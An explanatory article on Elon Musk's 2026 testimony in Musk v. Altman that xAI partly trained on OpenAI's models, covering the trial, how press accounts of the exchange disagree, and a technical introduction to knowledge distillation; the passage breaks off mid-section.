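# Elon Musk's testimony that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models

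## What was the Musk v. OpenAI trial about, and how did it end?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in a United States federal court against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the people who run it. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and he accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 30 April, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his rival company, xAI, had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this and, when the lawyer pressed him, answered "Partly". The lawsuit was not about whether xAI had done this, and the court never ruled on it.

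### The parties

OpenAI's founding mission was to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, and Musk supplied most of its early money. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) puts his contribution at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. That is the usual figure, though some summaries in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* give $45 million.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The following year, OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on what investors could earn, because they needed capital for computing and staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose) called OpenAI Group, and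 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. By the time of the trial, the business was valued at $852 billion.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive and co-founder Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which he accused of helping the others. The claims that reached the jury were Musk's own, not xAI's.

Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a for-profit competitor to OpenAI, and he testified that it had a few hundred employees. Its main product is the chatbot Grok. By May 2026 xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026), and both SpaceX and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk's AI business has since appeared in court reporting as "SpaceXAI", as in Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

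### A few terms

ChatGPT and Grok both run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. The choices depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the model's output comes close to example text.

A company that has trained an AI model can publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. Or it can keep the parameters private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. OpenAI keeps the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT private, so a rival can't simply copy them, but it can collect the models' answers and train its own model on them. Training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities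 is called distillation.

### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed again in federal court on 5 August 2024. The federal case was originally much broader and included racketeering and fraud claims. In January 2026, according to Law360, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had said there was "plenty of evidence" to put to a jury, refused to decide the case in OpenAI's favour without a trial and cut back some of the claims against Microsoft. Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April, two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

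Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman survived to trial. The first was breach of charitable trust, which means accepting money for a charitable purpose and then failing to keep to that purpose. Musk's lawyers said that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's turn to profit broke it. The second was unjust enrichment, which means gaining something it would be unfair to keep, in this case the wealth that Altman and Brockman stood to draw from the for-profit company. Microsoft faced a dependent claim of aiding and abetting. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, the judge told jurors that if they cleared OpenAI, Microsoft was clear as well.

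In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo conceded that Musk had not opposed a for-profit subsidiary, provided that it supported the nonprofit. Musk's complaint was that this relationship had reversed, first as the capped-profit subsidiary grew and then when the cap was removed. Molo also showed the jury entries from Brockman's private journal about possibly making as much as $1 billion. In response to the argument that the nonprofit was now very rich, Molo said that a man who robs a bank of $1 million cannot defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind, Bloomberg Government reports.

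OpenAI denied that there was any trust to breach. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no document or witness showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, and that Musk had taken part in discussions about a for-profit arm before he left. Daniel Hemel, a New York University law professor who testified as an expert, said that for-profit affiliates are close to the norm among large nonprofits. Eddy said the foundation's assets were worth roughly $200 billion.

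Musk wanted up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and an order undoing the 2025 conversion. Accounts differ on who would have received the money. Bloomberg Government reports that it would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, as Musk had asked. But KTVU reports that the judge had told his lawyers either to proceed on the basis that Musk would receive the damages or to drop the case, and that she rebuked Molo on the last day for telling jurors "we are not asking for money". The judge plainly wanted jurors to distinguish what Musk intended to do with an award from what the law would have given him.

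### What OpenAI said in its defence

One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a period after which a person can no longer sue over a wrong, so this defence depended on when Musk learned of the alleged betrayal. Musk said his view of his co-founders had gone from enthusiasm to a loss of confidence and then, in late 2022, to the thought, as Ortutay quotes him, that "these guys are betraying their promise". That late date helped his case, though it may still be accurate. Eddy answered that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk's contributions stopped, and that Musk had shown no violation before then. OpenAI said Musk had known about the for-profit plans all along and sued only once OpenAI had become a formidable competitor to xAI.

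The defendants also argued that Musk's real motive was to gain an advantage for xAI, and that his claims should fail because he had done what he was complaining of. In closing arguments, Eddy asked why Musk had not set up xAI as a nonprofit with open technology if he truly believed that advanced AI had to come from one. Altman testified that Musk had wanted total control of any for-profit OpenAI and had at one point proposed to hold 90% of the equity.

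This second defence made xAI's conduct a natural subject for OpenAI's lawyers. According to AI Law Wiki, the judge indicated on 29 April that Musk's testimony may have "opened the door" to more questions about xAI, and the distillation question came the next day. It is less clear how much the answer could have helped OpenAI. If xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, that would fit the picture of Musk as a competitor with a commercial interest in the result. It would do much less to show that he had engaged in the same conduct, since distilling a rival's model is different from turning a charity into a business.

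### The jury, the questioning and the calendar

Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into a liability phase and a later remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported shortly before it opened. Advisory juries are rare. They hear the evidence and return a verdict, but the judge doesn't have to follow it. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, points out in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, although a jury's agreement lends the outcome some legitimacy.

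Musk answered questions from Molo first and was then cross-examined by William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI. In cross-examination, a lawyer may ask leading questions, which contain the answer the lawyer wants and leave the witness to accept or reject it. On 29 April, Musk told Savitt that his questions were "designed to trick me essentially" and that a simple answer would mislead the jury. The judge then asked Musk to answer true or false whether OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in December 2015. He said yes, but compared such questions to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. When he answered "Partly" to the question about distillation the next day, he was again resisting a lawyer who wanted a yes or no.

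Reports number the trial days differently. Jury selection took place on Monday 27 April, and Musk testified on 28, 29 and 30 April. His last day on the stand, Thursday 30 April, was day three of the trial if counted from the opening statements on the 28th. KTVU's log has 5 May as day six, so it must have counted 30 April as day four. AI Law Wiki uses both labels for 30 April. The court generally sat from Monday to Thursday between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., so it did not sit on Friday 1 May.

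According to the notice *Musk v. Altman trial* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the court's live audio stream started only on 4 May, after Musk had finished testifying, and the court forbade anyone to record it. The public therefore could not hear the distillation exchange on the stream, and accounts of it come from the reporters in the room and the official transcript.

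Testimony ended on 13 May and the lawyers made their closing arguments the next day.

### The verdict and what came after

The verdict form contained eight questions, starting with the time limits. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) noted before deliberations that these first questions could end the jury's work early. According to its summary, Musk's claims were in time only if he learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, or after November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The American Bazaar gives a separate cut-off for each of the three counts: 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The two August dates are exactly three years and two years before Musk filed in federal court, consistent with KTVU's description of a limit of two to three years. If the jury had believed that Musk first understood what was happening in late 2022, he would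 have been in time on every count.

On Monday 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had waited too long. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as the court's own the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The claims "are dismissed as untimely", according to Fortune (2026), citing CNBC. The planned second phase, on remedies, was no longer needed.

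The Decoder (2026) points out that the jurors answered only the timing questions on the form. They therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charitable trust, or on whether Musk's own conduct should have counted against him. Nor is the verdict a ruling on xAI's training methods. Musk gave his answer about distillation under oath on 30 April, but the court did not need to weigh it.

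Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the decision sets a precedent for looting charities. The judge suggested that he might face an uphill battle, according to Fortune. That is plausible because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and when someone learned something is largely a question of fact. The reports from May establish only that Musk announced an appeal, so it remains unclear whether he filed one or how far it has progressed.

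The appeal in Musk v. OpenAI is easy to confuse with xAI's appeal in a separate lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of stealing xAI's trade secrets. Another federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that lawsuit on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). By 13 July xAI had filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

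## What was Musk asked about xAI's training, and what did he answer?

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk four questions about xAI and OpenAI's technology. Musk said he knew what distillation was and that AI companies generally do it. When Savitt took this for a yes, Musk answered "Partly", then said that companies normally use other AIs to "validate" their own. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* has the fullest account and gives the exchange line by line. Other journalists' reports largely agree but differ in wording, and one Reuters article presents Musk's last answer as a response to a different question.

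### The exchange in WIRED's record

On Thursday, the second day of his cross-examination, Savitt questioned Musk for about an hour while Altman and Brockman watched, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). Musk had spent much of Wednesday disputing the questions. In live notes for The Verge, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) described him as "notably more subdued" on Thursday and readier to give a plain yes or no. He was less direct when asked about distillation.

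Savitt began by asking whether Musk knew what distillation is, a sensible first question because a witness who has defined a term in his own words can't easily say later that he misunderstood it. Musk replied, "It means to use one AI model to train another AI model." His definition is broader than WIRED's, in which a smaller model learns to mimic a larger and more capable one. But it does include the word "train", so his later answers about distillation are about training.

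Savitt asked, "Has xAI done that with OpenAI?" The word "that" referred to Musk's definition, so Savitt was asking whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. He did not name a specific model from either company or ask about a time period or an amount of data. He never mentions Grok in WIRED's record.

Musk answered, "Generally all the AI companies [do that]." The bracketed words are WIRED's, so either Musk left the sentence unfinished or the reporter did not catch the end of it. Taken literally, this does not answer Savitt's question, which was about xAI's use of OpenAI's models. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement could also be true if xAI had trained on another rival's model but never on OpenAI's. Still, it is hard to hear the answer as a no, because if xAI had never done this, Musk had good reason to say so to a lawyer who was trying to show that it had.

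Savitt then said, "So that's a yes." Musk replied, "Partly." He accepted the description to some degree, but did not say how much or in what respect.

The last question was wider: "Has OpenAI technology been used in any way to develop xAI?" It also covered uses other than training. Musk had in effect already answered yes, because partly training xAI's models on OpenAI's is a use of OpenAI technology. This time he did not say yes, but replied, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." Validating a model here means testing it, grading it or comparing it with another. A developer might give the same questions to its own model and a rival's to see which does better, without having to train on the rival's answers.

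With this reply, Musk may have been explaining what he meant by "Partly", and so retreating from an admission about training to a much milder one about testing. Or he may have been answering the new question, so that his admission about training still stood and he was adding a second use of OpenAI's models. The second reading fits WIRED's record better, because Savitt had by then moved on from training to use "in any way". But Musk could still have used the wider question to soften an answer he regretted.

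### Where the accounts disagree

The meaning of Musk's remark about validation depends largely on which question came just before it, and the reports differ most on this point. The Verge's *Elon Musk confirms xAI used OpenAI’s models to train Grok* and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* both mix short quotations with paraphrase. TechRound quotes part of The New York Times's version. Reuters published two versions, one in its news story of 30 April and one in a list of highlights the next day, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026).

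| Account | Question about training | Musk's reply | What led to the "validate" remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Whether xAI had done "that" (distillation) with OpenAI | "Generally all the AI companies", then "Partly" | A question whether OpenAI technology had played any part in developing xAI |
| The New York Times, in TechRound | Whether xAI had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI | "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies"; also "partly" | Not in the passage TechRound gives from the Times |
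| The Verge | Whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology | "generally all the AI companies" do it, then "Partly" | Musk said it "when pressed" |
| TechCrunch | Whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI models to train Grok | It is a general practice, then "Partly" | No mention of the remark |
| Reuters, 30 April | Not given | xAI used OpenAI to train its own models | Musk added it to that admission |
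| Reuters, 1 May | Why Musk used OpenAI to train xAI if he considered its model a danger | The "validate" remark is the reply | The same question |

All of these accounts are consistent with Musk having admitted some training on OpenAI's models. Four of the five news organisations include the word "partly". The exception is Reuters, whose first story reports Musk as saying only that xAI used OpenAI to train its models. Someone who read only that story would think he had admitted more than he did.

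The quoted versions of Musk's remark about the industry differ less. WIRED and The Verge both have "all the AI companies", while the Times has only "A.I. companies". The Times quotes a complete sentence in which Musk clearly says that AI companies distil one another. In WIRED's version, that meaning comes from the question and two bracketed words. The gist is the same, but the Times version doesn't support quoting Musk as saying that *all* AI companies distil their rivals.

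According to TechRound, the Times reported Musk as saying that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI technology to train its own models. In WIRED's record, he says only "partly", in reply to "So that's a yes". The Times' version is a fair paraphrase of the exchange, but it makes his answer look more specific than it was, as if he had been describing a proportion of the training.

Reports differ on whether the questions were about Grok or xAI. TechCrunch reports that the lawyer asked about Grok's training. The Verge names Grok in its headline, but its article mentions only xAI's models. WIRED, the only one to quote the questions at length, has Savitt asking about xAI throughout. Until there is better evidence of the wording, it is safer to report that Musk accepted that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models. The claim that Grok was trained on OpenAI's models is an inference from this, though a natural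 one, since Grok is xAI's main product.

The serious conflict is over "validate." In Reuters' article of 1 May, Musk is asked why he used OpenAI to train xAI if he thought the model dangerous. He does not dispute that he did so, and he offers an odd justification, since validating a model is not a reason to train on it. In WIRED's record, nobody mentions danger, and Musk is asked whether OpenAI's technology had any role at all.

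WIRED's version is probably the better guide to the order of the questions, because it gives both sides of the exchange, while the Reuters article reduces more than seven hours of testimony to a few highlights. The Verge's "when pressed" also fits WIRED's sequence, as does Reuters' story from the day before, in which Musk adds the remark straight after the admission. But Savitt may well have asked about danger too. He had been questioning Musk about AI safety since Wednesday, and a reporter summarising the testimony could easily have joined a question from one moment to an answer from another.

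The headlines vary more than the articles do. WIRED, which has the most detailed record, is the most cautious and writes that Musk "seemingly" admitted the distillation. The Verge says he confirmed it, and TechCrunch says he testified to it. Two weeks later, Lopatto (2026) described a broader admission in *Closing time*, her Verge account of the trial's last day of argument, writing that Musk admitted xAI had distilled "other models, including OpenAI's". Musk's remark about the industry may suggest that xAI distilled other companies' models too, but in the reports from 30 April, Savitt asks only about OpenAI.

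### Why the wording is uncertain

WIRED warns that its record is the exchange "as best as WIRED could capture it". The reporters could not check their notes against the court's public audio stream, which did not start until the following Monday. Musk and Savitt also often talked over each other. On Thursday, Musk complained that few of his answers would be complete, "especially when you cut me off all the time". Two careful listeners could easily write down a short, half-finished sentence differently in these conditions.

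News organisations were also publishing during the trial, and some of their reports contained mistakes. Reuters' story of 30 April, for instance, says Savitt's earlier cross-examination of Musk took place on Tuesday, but it was on Wednesday. The error doesn't concern distillation, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single connecting word, such as "adding", in the same story.

The published quotations come from journalists and are best treated as close approximations. The official transcript of 30 April would be more reliable than any account in the table, because a court reporter can ask a witness to repeat something and journalists in the gallery can't. Courthouse News reports that this happened on Musk's first day on the stand, when the court reporter stopped him and asked him to repeat a phrase about making life "interplanetary". The transcript would also show what Savitt asked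 immediately before Musk spoke of validation.

Some accounts of the day leave the exchange out. Lopatto and Robertson's notes cover Savitt's questions about the term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm, the openness of Grok and Musk's list of companies, but don't record a question about distillation. Bay City News' report of the same cross-examination, in The Mendocino Voice (2026), doesn't mention it either. Many others reported the exchange, so these omissions are not evidence that it didn't happen. They do show that it was brief enough for a reporter following the argument about charitable trusts to leave out.

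### What OpenAI stood to gain from the answer

Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers wanted jurors to see the lawsuit as a competitor's attempt to undercut OpenAI's rapid growth and help xAI. OpenAI also claimed that Musk was bitter about its success after he left, according to Reuters. To make the argument about competition persuasive, Savitt had to address Musk's habit of playing down how much his companies competed with OpenAI.

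Savitt started on this as soon as he began cross-examining Musk on Wednesday. Musk had played down Tesla's AI ambitions earlier in the day, so Savitt showed a 2026 post in which Musk predicted that Tesla would be among the companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly everything people can. Musk said this was a long-term prospect and that Tesla wasn't working on it now. Later that day, he said that xAI was one of several companies pursuing AGI and would probably not build it first, Lopatto and Robertson report.

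The distillation question also challenged the idea that xAI and OpenAI barely compete, since a company that trains its models on OpenAI's is trying to give its own product some of the same abilities. The answer was also embarrassing for Musk as the plaintiff. He kept telling the jury that OpenAI's leaders had stolen a charity, yet he accepted, at least in part, that his own company had used what they had built.

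The answer only partly helped OpenAI. If xAI needed to learn from OpenAI's models, it was presumably behind OpenAI, as Musk had been saying. Later on Thursday he described xAI as the smallest of the leading AI companies. Savitt could reply that a company that is behind has more reason to want a court to hold back its rival. The admission fits OpenAI's theory of motive, but it fits Musk's description of xAI nearly as well, and it could not by itself show why he sued.

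The distillation question also fit with others about what Musk had taken from OpenAI. On Wednesday, WIRED reports, Savitt used emails and texts from 2017 to ask whether Musk had squeezed OpenAI by withholding money and hiring away key researchers. In one email, about hiring OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy for Tesla while Musk sat on OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that OpenAI's people were "gonna want to kill me but it had to be done". On Thursday, Savitt brought out that Musk and several investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025, according to The Mendocino Voice. A juror might have connected distillation with these events, though no report describes Savitt doing so aloud.

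Reuters' version of 1 May suggests another purpose, which was to test whether Musk's fears about OpenAI were sincere. According to Lopatto and Robertson's notes, Judge Gonzalez Rogers would not let the lawyers go into the safety details of particular products, but she would allow some questions about xAI's safety record because Musk had contrasted for-profit with nonprofit motives in his testimony. Asking Musk why he built on a model he considered dangerous would have fit well within those limits. The lawyers would not have needed the judge's permission on safety to ask the question in WIRED's record, which tests whether xAI depended on the company Musk was suing.

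Savitt doesn't appear to have gone much further. In these accounts, he never asks which OpenAI models xAI used, when it used them, how much of its training data came from them or who approved it. He was more persistent about the term sheet, going through several rounds with Musk and confronting him with a deposition (testimony given under oath before trial). No report mentions a document or any earlier testimony about distillation. Savitt may have had nothing with which to press Musk, or he may have thought "Partly" was good enough and seen no advantage in letting Musk explain at length that everybody does it.

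Musk's own lawyer, Steven Molo, then questioned him again, in what is called redirect examination. According to Lopatto and Robertson's notes, Molo returned to the accusation that Musk had tried to cripple OpenAI. Musk said that he hired Karpathy only after Karpathy had decided to leave, and that as far as he knew, the end of his donations had not left OpenAI unable to pay for anything critical. The notes include no questions from Molo about distillation, but they also omit Savitt's questions about it, so they are only weak evidence that Molo did not raise it.

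### Reactions, and the closing arguments

Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called Musk's answer perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then. TechCrunch explained that it was newsworthy because people in the industry had widely assumed that American AI companies distil one another's models, and now a company's head had testified to a case of it. Neither OpenAI nor xAI immediately responded to WIRED's request for comment.

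The exchange made less of an impression as an event in the trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) appeared the same day, and distillation is not among the seven stumbles listed at the start. These include the concessions Savitt extracted over Molo's objections, the documents that contradicted Musk's testimony, and Musk raising his voice after saying he never loses his temper. Most of these damaged Musk as a witness. His answer, "Partly", was evasive, but it did not contradict any of his known earlier statements, and Savitt had not caught him in a falsehood.

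This may be why the answer seems to have played no part in OpenAI's closing argument on 14 May. Neither Bloomberg Government's report nor the most detailed report of that day, by Bay City News in The Mendocino Voice (2026), mentions distillation. According to Bay City News, Sarah Eddy spoke first for OpenAI and used a series of documents to contradict Musk's claim that his donations came with conditions. Savitt then attacked Musk's credibility and motives. He told the jury, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way," and pointed out that Musk had not come to court to hear the arguments.

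In closing, OpenAI's counsel returned to the theme behind the question, arguing that Musk was trying to attack a competitor, according to Atkins (2026) in *'Who's Telling The Truth?' Musk-OpenAI Fight Goes To Jury*. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that Musk's own misconduct should prevent him from winning, as Axios' *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial* (2026) reports. Lawyers could have mentioned xAI's training on OpenAI's models in either argument, but no account of the closings reports that they did.

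OpenAI's lawyers probably left the distillation admission out of their closing arguments or gave it very little time. In *Closing time*, written on the day of those arguments, Lopatto picked the admission as the best piece of gossip in the whole trial and traced it to the trial's first week. If Eddy or Savitt had reminded the jury of it that afternoon, she would have had good reason to report it. But news reports are summaries, so they can't rule out a passing reference.

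### Whether it affected the result

The jury and the judge decided the case on timing alone, so Musk's testimony about distillation has no direct bearing on the result. The latest cut-off date for any of his claims was in August 2022, and he did not launch xAI until 2023. Any training xAI did on OpenAI's outputs must therefore have come after the relevant period and could not show what Musk knew during it.

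The exchange about xAI could have affected the verdict indirectly. Musk's case on timing relied heavily on his own word that he understood what was happening only in late 2022, and jurors who found him evasive about xAI might have been less inclined to believe him about OpenAI. Nobody can rule this out, because jurors don't publish their reasons. But they had seen many other exchanges that bore on his credibility, several of them much worse for him.

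On the same Thursday, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen showed Musk a post he had written on 24 September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model. Musk had written, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." He testified that Altman had reassured him afterwards. Towards the end of the cross-examination, Musk also said he had told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" and ought to change its name. Cohen mentioned the post again at the end of his closing argument, telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet".

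## How is one AI model used to train another?

The usual method is to ask one model, the teacher, many questions and train a second model, the student, to answer as the teacher did. How much the student can learn depends on what the developer can see of the teacher. A company that owns the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer. An outsider, such as xAI in OpenAI's case, gets little more than finished text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a student can still learn a lot from text, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning. A developer can also have a rival's model grade its own model's answers, which becomes training when the grades affect what the student learns.

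### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google, gave the technique its name. The most accurate systems were often ensembles, groups of networks that pool their predictions, but an ensemble could require too much computation to run for a large number of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed an ensemble into a single model, and Hinton and colleagues proposed a more general way to do it.

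An image classifier gives each possible label a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Hinton and colleagues note that a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but will make that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot. Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a BMW a score of 4 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 62.99, gives the probabilities. At T = 2, the formula halves the scores before taking the exponentials.

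| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

A student given only the right answer learns that the picture shows a car. The teacher's probabilities also show that a car is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which is useful when the next picture shows a van. This information is faint at temperature T = 1, where the two wrong labels share only 13% of the probability, and stronger at T = 2, where they share a third.

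The student then trains on a loss, a number that measures its error and that training tries to reduce. In the form now common, the loss has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q) + α · T² · KL(p′ ‖ q′)

The first part is the cross-entropy H between the correct label y and the student's probabilities q at T = 1. With a single correct label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave that label. The second part compares the teacher's softened probabilities p′ with the student's, q′, both at temperature T, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ/q′ᵢ), which is zero when the two sets are identical. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second part as a cross-entropy too, but the two versions differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so the student learns the same thing either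 way. They usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the teacher.

Suppose a student swaps the teacher's scores for the two wrong labels, giving 4 to car, 0 to garbage truck and 2 to carrot. It gives "car" the same probability as the teacher, 0.867, so the first part of the loss is 0.143 for both and doesn't reflect the mistake. The divergence penalizes the mistake by 0.203 when T = 1 and 0.155 when T = 2. Multiplied by T², the second figure becomes 0.619, about three times the penalty at T = 1. The factor T² is needed because raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments that come from the teacher's probabilities, roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change how much the teacher's probabilities count relative to the correct label.

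Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the smaller network's overall tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

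The effect extended beyond digits to speech recognition, where a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy that came from combining ten models.

A language model makes the same kind of choice each time it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word), but from a whole vocabulary instead of three labels. The student can therefore be trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every position in a text. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) compared students trained on all the teacher's probabilities with students trained on only those of the most likely tokens. Using the top 15 tokens, about 0.01% of the vocabulary, kept average scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, within half a percentage point of those from using all of them. This result suggests that an API returning the top fifteen probabilities with each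 token would reveal most of the information distillation can use.

### Learning from text alone

A company that sells access to a proprietary model has good reason not to return the model's token probabilities. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a developer who receives only text cannot compute the usual comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Even with access to the probabilities, the comparison is awkward if the two models divide text into different tokens.

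The standard way round this came from machine translation, where Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush proposed it in 2016. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes it in three steps: train a large teacher, have it translate a set of sentences, and train the student on the sentences paired with the teacher's translations. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) shows that this is standard distillation with the temperature lowered towards zero. In the BMW example, the probabilities at T = 0.5 are already 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and in the limit they become 1, 0 and 0, so the student learns only the teacher's top answer and nothing about how likely the alternatives were.

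An outsider could recover some of this by asking the same question many times, if the API picks its answers at random according to the model's probabilities. But at T = 1, "carrot" would come up about once in 63 requests, and a long answer would require repeated requests at every token.

In practice, developers use each prompt once or a few times and rely on having many prompts, so they start by collecting them. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built two datasets. For a narrow one of factual questions, they started with ten examples and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more. For a broad one, they gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, so they didn't need to use OpenAI's API for it.

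Once the teacher has answered, the developer will usually want to filter the answers. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used questions with known answers. Their program extracted the final answer from each response, checked it, asked again if it was wrong, and kept only the correct responses, about 283,000 from each of two teachers. This filtering makes the student's training material more accurate than the teacher's ordinary output. It also leaves fewer hard questions, because the teacher gets more of those wrong. One teacher got 68.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

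The last step is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position in the answer, the student model receives the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. Its loss falls as it assigns more probability to the teacher's next token. *SODA* (2026) states that the loss is summed over the tokens in the answer, not those in the prompt.

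Developers use the same loss to fine-tune a model on text written by people. The procedure doesn't depend on where the answers came from, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the web pages used to train its V3 base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of that training.

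### Does ability pass over, or only style?

Evidence from 2023 suggested that a model trained on another model's output picks up its style more than its factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after training on a broad set of conversations, compared with ChatGPT's score of 31.

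The student had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the model's answer also contained one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. The raters liked the confident tone and missed the errors. The narrow dataset worked much better, raising the same model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, so the student did gain ability in the area its training data focused on. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that imitation mainly helps it use knowledge it already has. They advised developers to build better base models instead.

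DeepSeek's results in January 2025 were far more favourable to distillation. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. For comparison, it separately trained one of the same base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. That run lasted more than 10,000 steps and covered mathematics, programming and science. The scores are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

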